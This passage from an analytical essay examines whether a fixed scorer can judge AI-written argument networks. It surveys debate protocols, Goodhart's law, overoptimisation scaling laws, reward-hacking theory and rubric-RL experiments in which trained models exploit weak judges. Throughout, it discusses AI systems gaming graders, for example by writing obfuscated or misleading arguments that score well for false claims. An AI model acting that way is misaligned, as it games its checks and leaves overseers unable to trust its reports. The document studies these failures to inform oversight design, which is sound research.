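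More accurate scores for single steps wouldn't solve this. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one is wrong, and nobody has any idea which. The right probability for each step is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Multiplying these gives 0.37, although the chance that the whole argument is sound is zero, because multiplying treats the errors as independent and here one error is certain. Reviewers who see only one node may have even less doubt about it. If predicted agreement is 0.9999 at every node, the toy scorer gives the network 0.90. An honest network with the same figures also gets 0.90, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the flawed network would exclude the honest one too.

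Barstad's scorer has an advantage over a judge who takes samples, because it can run predictions for every node. Barnes and Christiano consider a similar setup in which, with enough computing power, both debaters could write out their entire arguments and a model trained to imitate a human could check them for flaws. But this requires the AI to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a reviewer to notice the error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be too long for an AI to write out in a form humans can judge, even when the form an AI can judge is short. If the AI stops breaking the argument down earlier, at steps that sound plausible, reviewers can accept a step that contains the error.

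Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find even one flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, says which, and splits that subclaim in the next round.

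The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, provided the prover gets the direction of the error right. Before the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability for a claim and what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimator's probability and a human's judgement.

Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

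They prove that an estimator can prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, two assumptions must hold: the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't create a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

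For example, suppose the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means flipping one-sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, flipping one at random overturns it. Each subclaim then has only a 1% chance of being flipped, so ρ is 100.

The guarantee has substantial limits. It holds on average over a set of questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The most important limit on where the guarantee applies is that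 an honest prover can lose if it has only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

In October 2026, four researchers who had all worked on that paper removed some of these limits. In their protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second AI either shows that a split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first AI loses, or picks a random subclaim to examine. Suppose the first AI says that two-thirds of the relevant papers support a claim, when in truth most don't. It must then have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers, so a random paper from the supposedly favourable ones has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. But if it says that 50 out of 99 papers are favourable, one misdescribed paper could change the result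 and the opponent would have to check all 50, so the rules don't allow that argument.

If sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1/64, so 300 debates would catch the false answer more than 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims per split, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

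Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't inspect how people reach them. The number of questions has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ. When every subclaim must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the protocol needs essentially as many questions as checking them all would.

This is awkward for argument networks, because Barstad expects the least wiggle room in mathematics and computer science, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proving such subclaims separately in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keeping debate for less precise claims. Barstad similarly suggests having reviewers approve an inference rule once and letting a computer apply it. A fixed scorer could also reject networks that collapse when one node fails, but this would limit what it could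 evaluate, and the debate theorems wouldn't apply to it.

Those theorems also treat human judgement as correct. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied what happens when AIs learn from a judge who is sometimes wrong. They show that on some problems the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to something like 50 mistakes. This is a worst case, and it concerns training debaters, not scoring finished networks, but it is a reason to suspect that a few human errors could cause many mistakes.

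### Can hard reasoning be split into small steps?

Even a perfect scorer is useless for claims whose good arguments don't fit into reviewable nodes. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience without being able to derive it from anything simpler. Lechner and colleagues similarly suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from computation than from having learned facts that people haven't.

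Barstad raises a version of this objection himself. He compares it to a child who keeps asking "why?", where precise answers branch in many directions and adults rarely give them. A small step can depend on many unfamiliar concepts. People also have little short-term memory and can't picture higher-dimensional shapes. Splitting an argument makes each node shorter, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much a reviewer must learn in order to understand it.

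His main answer is that a network can establish a claim indirectly. Someone who can't calculate 535.445⁴³² in their head can still write a program that does. Similarly, a network could show that a certain function always returns a number larger than its input, run the function, and conclude that one number is larger than another without any reviewer comparing the two. The honest argument about RSA-2048 also works this way. Reviewers follow a proof that the test identifies non-primes correctly, and then a computer runs the test, so nobody has to find a factor.

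This is a good answer when there is a manageable proof that the program works, but it is less convincing for learned judgement. Suppose an AI recognises a disease from scans but can't explain how. It could cite its record on 10,000 earlier scans, but it would also have to assume that the new scan is relevantly similar to them, which reviewers may be unable to judge. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify through debate, and they have looked for ways to trust what models learn from data instead.

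Barstad says he is agnostic about how far computer-checked reasoning can extend beyond mathematics. He suspects that people formalise so little of their reasoning partly because it takes too long, which would matter much less if AIs did the work and software predicted the reviews.

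## Why does a harder search make the same scoring function less reliable?

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the arguments an AI could write for a false claim would pass the scorer. A single argument picked at random will almost certainly fail. But if the AI writes N arguments independently and submits the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is 1/10,000. That is about 1% for 100 arguments, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000, all with the same scorer.

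Searching also helps the AI support true claims, whose arguments should pass more often. Suppose one in 100 of those pass, and half of all claims are true. The last column below gives the chance that a claim is true once the AI has found a passing argument for it:

| Arguments searched | Pass found, true claim | Pass found, false claim | Claim is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
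| 100 | 63% | 1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 91% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 61% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.995% | 50% |

Searching over 100 arguments is worthwhile because the AI can then support most true claims, and a pass is still almost as reliable as before. After searching over 100,000, the AI finds a passing argument for practically every claim, so a pass no longer helps distinguish true claims from false ones.

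An AI can also learn which kinds of step pass instead of picking at random. If this makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, 1,000 attempts are about as likely to produce a passing argument as 10,000 random ones. So even operators who know how many networks the AI wrote may not know how hard it searched. A false claim is safe from every search only if no passing argument for it exists.

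### Selecting on error

An argument can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If an argument scores u, its expected quality is u/2. The two parts have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score on average.

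Here is what happens on average when the AI submits the highest-scoring of N arguments:

| N | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this model, a harder search still finds better arguments, but the scorer overrates the winner by more and more. How much of a high score reflects quality depends on how noisy the scorer is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions: quality's share of an above-average score is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, only a tenth of a high score reflects quality.

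### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Returns on financial assets are a standard example of heavy tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors, demanding a higher score can eventually achieve nothing. As the required score rises towards infinity, the expected quality of whatever passes falls back to the average quality of all arguments. Their result has these conditions:

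- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- Error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Roughly, if two errors add up to something huge, a single one of them is almost certainly responsible.
- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. Formally, for some p greater than 1, tᵖ times the chance that quality exceeds t, divided by the chance that error exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

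For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Then one argument in 10,000 has an error above 100, while a quality of even 10 is almost impossible. An argument that scores 100 does so because of a huge error, and its quality could be anywhere in the ordinary range.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error is independent of quality, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, then the expected quality of what passes grows without bound as the required score rises. But the quality of an argument for a false claim presumably does have an upper limit, because no such argument can be sound, however long the AI searches. Once the AI reaches that limit, any further gain in score has to come from error.

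El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the mismatch between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak effect, where further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that a hard search will find good arguments if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the scorer is exactly right about every argument whose quality is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre arguments in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scorer is unbiased at every level of quality, but about 0.13% of all arguments are mediocre ones that score above 6, while only one in a billion has a quality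 above 6. A hard search for high scores therefore returns mediocre arguments almost every time. A scorer of argument networks could easily have this flaw, since reviewers may agree about excellent and terrible steps and be least predictable about the ones in the middle.

To see which kind of tail real scorers have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to predict which responses people prefer). They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, then used an optimisation method to search for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found no extreme rewards. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so 46,000 samples are weak evidence about the highest-scoring ones.

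Capping the score removes heavy tails. The toy scorer from the earlier sections can't give a score above 1, which limits how far it can overrate an argument. But a misleading network that scores 0.95 still looks as good as an honest one with the same score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it "for control purposes". People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and each can affect a scorer of arguments.

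Regressional Goodhart is the selection on error described above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Among argument networks, the top scorer will tend to be one whose approval the predictor happened to overestimate. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its scores accordingly. In the normal model, operators could halve every score.

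In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which score and quality are correlated. Gao and colleagues mention that longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length. A scorer might similarly learn from human-written steps that short steps are clear. An AI could then shorten its steps until they leave out the conditions that make them valid.

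Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. Careful authors define their terms and also reason well, so human-written networks with many definitions may be sounder than those with few. If the scorer rewards definitions, the AI will write more of them, but its reasoning won't improve.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. For example, the AI might choose an ambiguous word because it expects the reviewers of each node to pick whichever reading suits that node. Halving the score doesn't fix this, because the size of the error depends on how good the AI is at causing it.

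*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional effects. The first objection is fair for argument networks, since an AI could choose almost any flaw on purpose. The categories are still useful for deciding what to do about a flaw.

In the normal model, more search always improves the expected quality of the winner, and in the counting example, choosing from 100 arguments worked much better than taking just one. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues for a stronger version of the law, in which even weak attempts to optimise a measure make people more likely to miss their real target. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, given these two examples.

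### Divergence and overoptimisation curves

Counting arguments works when an AI picks from a list, but training changes which arguments it writes in the first place. Researchers often put both kinds of search on one scale, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the AI's original behaviour. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, and then average over the outputs the changed system produces. For a system that submits the best of n outputs, the usual formula is

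KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms this gives 3.6 for n = 100, 8.2 for 10,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. At these sizes, a search ten times as large adds only about 2.3.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, a search can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n attempts, which should hold for long argument networks.

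Developers often penalise divergence during training so that the AI stays close to its original behaviour, where the scorer is more reliable. This penalty can also fail when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so that the AI initially has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above 1,000. Raising that chance to one in 1,000 increases its average score by 1.5, at a divergence of only 0.013. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in a million brings the same gain at a divergence of about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed score, for any average score and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy (a rule for choosing what to do, possibly at random) reaches that score within that limit. If the heavy tail comes from error, such a policy may be no better than the original. They don't claim that training would necessarily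 find it.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as divergence grows. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. Its score was the reference score (they call it the gold score). They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, which supplied the proxy score. They then optimised against the proxy, either by picking the best of up to 60,000 responses or by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to get higher scores.

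Both methods raised the reference score at first and lowered it later, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in reference score:

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. It doesn't return to zero until d = 5, or about 200 billion responses. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

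They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise like that in the normal model would never make the reference score fall. They also think their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warn that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also can't detect the reference model's own mistakes.

This pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results.

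More recent work asks how much search a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system that learns from M comparisons between responses and may diverge from its original behaviour by at most K. The best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. If feedback is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power, so a system with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

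They tested the part about feedback with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they chose from up to 8,192 responses, and they recorded the highest average reference score reached at any amount of search. With noise-free comparisons, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. A curve proportional to log M fit almost as well, and with noisy comparisons it fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The results therefore support very slow growth more strongly than they support the square-root curve.

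This would seriously constrain Barstad's scheme, because human verdicts on nodes are slow to collect. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, 10,000 relevant comparisons can't support a useful search over more than roughly 50,000 candidates. The model assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A predictor that generalises well could do better, although the proxies in the experiment generalised to prompts they had never seen and their gains still grew slowly.

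Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of an agent capable enough to find the best possible plan for a fixed objective. Their objectives reward outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They prove that, under their conditions, an objective is safe only if it contains a very large amount of information about what people want. The required amount grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the objective must then identify many alternatives. For a coding agent, they imagine needing terabytes to identify a single outcome, and perhaps having to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

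Those figures are guesses, and the theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about the others, or about those outside a known cluster. Human preferences are surely more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information an objective contains, some way of using it with a limited amount of optimisation does better than no optimisation, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

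### When can no amount of optimisation go wrong?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out what conditions a scorer would have to meet to be safe under any search. It defines a proxy as hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but have lower true quality. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower true quality.

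The definition sounds modest, but it is very demanding. Suppose an AI can submit network A, B or C. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their scores are 0, 0.9 and 1, so the scorer ranks them correctly. Compare an AI that always submits B with one that submits C 70% of the time and A 30% of the time:

| Policy | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C 70%, A 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

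The AI that always submits B has the higher score but the lower quality, so this scorer is hackable even though it ranks A, B and C in the right order. It would also have to place B exactly halfway between A and C, because otherwise it would misrank B against some mixture of A and C.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies whenever the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning that for some policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its probabilities gives a policy that is also in the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Therefore, no useful simplification is completely safe. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only nearly deterministic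 policies, doesn't help, because those sets also contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never prefers a worse set of rooms to a better one. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

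They proved that any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of behaviour has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, these descriptions must not all lie on a single line.

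This supports Barstad's preference for a few tight templates. Hacking requires two policies that score and quality rank differently, so removing policies can eliminate such pairs but never create them. Requiring the AI to submit one network, without randomizing, also makes the set of policies finite. But the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which may not be the one the operators built, and even the Socrates template allowed about 10²¹ networks.

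Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a brilliant argument with a low score as a failure, even though an AI searching for high scores would be unlikely to find it. A hackable scorer may also never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what operators would worry about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with true reward under some base policy, and defines hacking as optimising that proxy in a way that leads to lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls this definition less strict. For argument networks, hacking would then mean that the search produces worse arguments than the AI would have written without it.

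### Turner's argument against optimising for a grader

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to combine an actor that produces plans with a grader that evaluates them, as many alignment proposals do. Suppose people want an AI to make diamonds, so they train the actor to find plans that the grader rates highly. Each rating is a smart person's best guess about how many diamonds the plan will produce. If the training works perfectly, the AI wants high ratings rather than diamonds. Among all possible plans, the highest ratings probably belong to plans that fool the grader, so this AI has an incentive to look for them.

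Turner contrasts this with an AI that values diamonds themselves and evaluates plans only as a means of getting them. Such an AI would have no reason to choose a plan that merely looks good, just as someone who wants to have fun wouldn't choose a plan that only tricks them into expecting fun. It could also foresee that searching every possible plan for the highest rating would find one that fools its own evaluation, and avoid such a search.

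Critics replied that instilling the right values is also hard. If training gives a capable AI slightly wrong values, it will pursue those, and the outcome could be just as bad. Turner answered that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI that truly cares about diamonds makes them, while an actor that faithfully pursues high ratings doesn't, even if its grader truly cares about diamonds. Another critic thought this gave too much weight to the number of things that can go wrong, since two small mismatches may be better than one large one.

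The critics also pointed out that a realistic AI might consider two or three plans rather than every possible one. One of them conceded that this doesn't make the AI safe by itself, because safety also depends on how the AI came up with those plans. Another reply was that the argument applies to simple, static graders but not necessarily to graders that improve along with the actor. That reply does little to help Barstad, whose scorer stays fixed during the search.

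Turner's argument seems right about the AI that Barstad describes, which by assumption does all it can to get a high score. Barstad accepts that such an AI will look for misleading arguments, so his plan depends on whether the AI, searching equally hard on both sides, can find arguments for a false claim that score as high as those for a true one.

### When do true claims keep their lead?

Suppose an argument's score is the scorer's error on that argument, plus 2 if the claim it supports is true. The errors are independent and have the same distribution for true and false claims. The AI searches N arguments for a true claim and N for a false one.

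If the scorer's errors can never exceed some limit, a threshold just above that limit works however hard the AI searches. No argument for a false claim can reach it, and if a claim is true, the AI will eventually find an argument that does. But operators would have to know the limit to set this threshold.

If errors follow a standard normal distribution, every fixed threshold eventually fails as the search grows. With a threshold of 4 and 1,000 arguments per side, the AI almost always finds a passing argument for the true claim and has a 3% chance of finding one for the false claim. With 100,000 arguments per side, the chance for the false claim rises to 96%. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces it to 3% and excludes almost no true claims. A threshold can therefore keep working if operators raise it as the search grows, but they would need to know how many arguments the AI actually tried.

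Comparing the best scores for the two sides avoids that difficulty, as long as the AI tries equally hard on both. Whether the comparison becomes more or less reliable depends on the tail of the errors. This table shows how often the true side has the higher best score:

| Distribution of errors | 1 argument per side | 10,000 arguments per side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 92% | over 99.9% |
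| Exponential (chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ) | 93% | 88% |
| Heavy-tailed (chance of an error above x is 1/x², for x ≥ 1) | 92% | 51% |

The three scorers look almost the same on single arguments, so a test with little search wouldn't reveal the difference. With normal errors, the largest errors on the two sides get closer together as the search gets harder, so the true side's lead of 2 decides the outcome. With exponential errors, the gap between them doesn't shrink, and the true side's win rate levels off at 88%. With heavy-tailed errors, the largest errors are around 100, so a lead of 2 hardly matters and the result is close to a coin toss.

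The lead can also disappear with normally distributed errors if the scorer is less consistent about arguments for false claims. If the standard deviation of its errors is 1.5 for false claims and still 1 for true ones, false claims catch up after roughly 20,000 arguments and lead from then on. The errors for false claims could vary more if misleading arguments are more varied than honest ones, or less like the steps the predictor was trained on. But an AI arguing for a true claim can use misleading steps as well as honest ones. If most tricks work equally well for either side, the honest arguments give true claims an advantage that a harder search doesn't remove.

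## What happens when language models are trained against a fixed scorer?

No one is known to have built Barstad's scorer, but researchers have trained language models against other fixed scorers, most often rubrics. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to mark an answer. For a medical question, an answer might earn three points for naming the likely diagnosis and one for advising the patient to see a doctor.

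Like an argument network, a rubric replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. But rubric criteria mostly check what an answer contains, while Barstad's step nodes test whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A model can therefore earn a high rubric score without making an argument.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in four separate runs, using a weak judge and a strong one on both medical and science questions. For each criterion k, with weight wₖ, the judge's verdict gₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

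R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the judge credits the first and last, R is 4/6, or 0.67. The general formula also allows negative weights for undesirable features, so an answer that avoids them gets a higher reward, but every weight in these runs was positive.

To check the rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. This panel supplied the reference score and was not used in training. On answers the model wrote before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

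They then measured what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited at that step but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If a model newly earns ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

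| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the reference score levelled off. The two judges' agreement with the panel had differed by only 9 to 16 percentage points, but by the end of the medical runs, the share of new credits given wrongly was about three times as high for the weak judge. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be once a model trains against it. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the same weak judge reached higher reference scores on medical questions, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

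The training still improved performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The panel makes mistakes too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on a separate set of answers, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak judge scored 74 to 76. The strong judge scored 80, about the same as the panel, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run, so the contrast between the judges is more convincing than the exact rates.

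### How judges give too much credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. They had one language model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions into types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge accepts an answer that contains only some of them. For example, the answer advises stopping a drug but leaves out the kidney test that the criterion also requires.
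- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The answer says to stop the drug but gives no reason, and the judge credits it with the reason anyway.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks for a warning about kidney damage, and the judge accepts a general discussion of side effects.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A better judge seems to make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

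Argument networks leave less room for partial credit and loose matching, because each assumption node holds one proposition and software can require identical wording at both ends of a link. Implied content seems harder to handle, because reviewers may also fill in missing assumptions without noticing.

### Accurate marking of an incomplete rubric

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

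The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote answers nearly three times as long, which included more of what the rubrics asked for but also more false claims. The link between the weights and these changes is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem.

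In the comparison without the rubric, the judges had instructions to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This bias toward shorter answers probably exaggerates the preference for the original model, but it doesn't explain the lower marks for factual correctness. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Stronger reviewers wouldn't help an argument-network scorer either if a network's conclusion answers a different question from the one the operators asked.

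### Resampling the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 prompts from outside the training data, and had both the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers. The training judge's score rose to 72%. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from a peak of 67.5%.

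The stronger judge is stricter, which explains much of the gap between 72% and 31%. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

One argument is that a fixed rubric gives the model a stable target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", are generic and appear in the rubrics for many prompts. If the model learns to satisfy this criterion with a tidy bulleted summary, later training rewards the same trick on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion.

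Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by four points on a single criterion, and another beats them by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of staying, both answers lead by two points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so training gets a noisier signal from an advantage that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

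The gains were modest. At 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The scores of models trained with dropout still fell after their peaks, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points on science questions. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than continuing with dropout, but operators need a reference score to know when training has peaked. Each setting had only one run.

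Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping such criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it improved the reference score further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to game.

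Resampling would give Barstad little protection against a strong enough search. It makes some tricks harder to learn, but an answer that the judge wrongly credits on every criterion gets full marks whichever criteria remain. A misleading network that passes all of the scorer's rules likewise gets full marks whichever rules remain.

### Repairing the rubric before training

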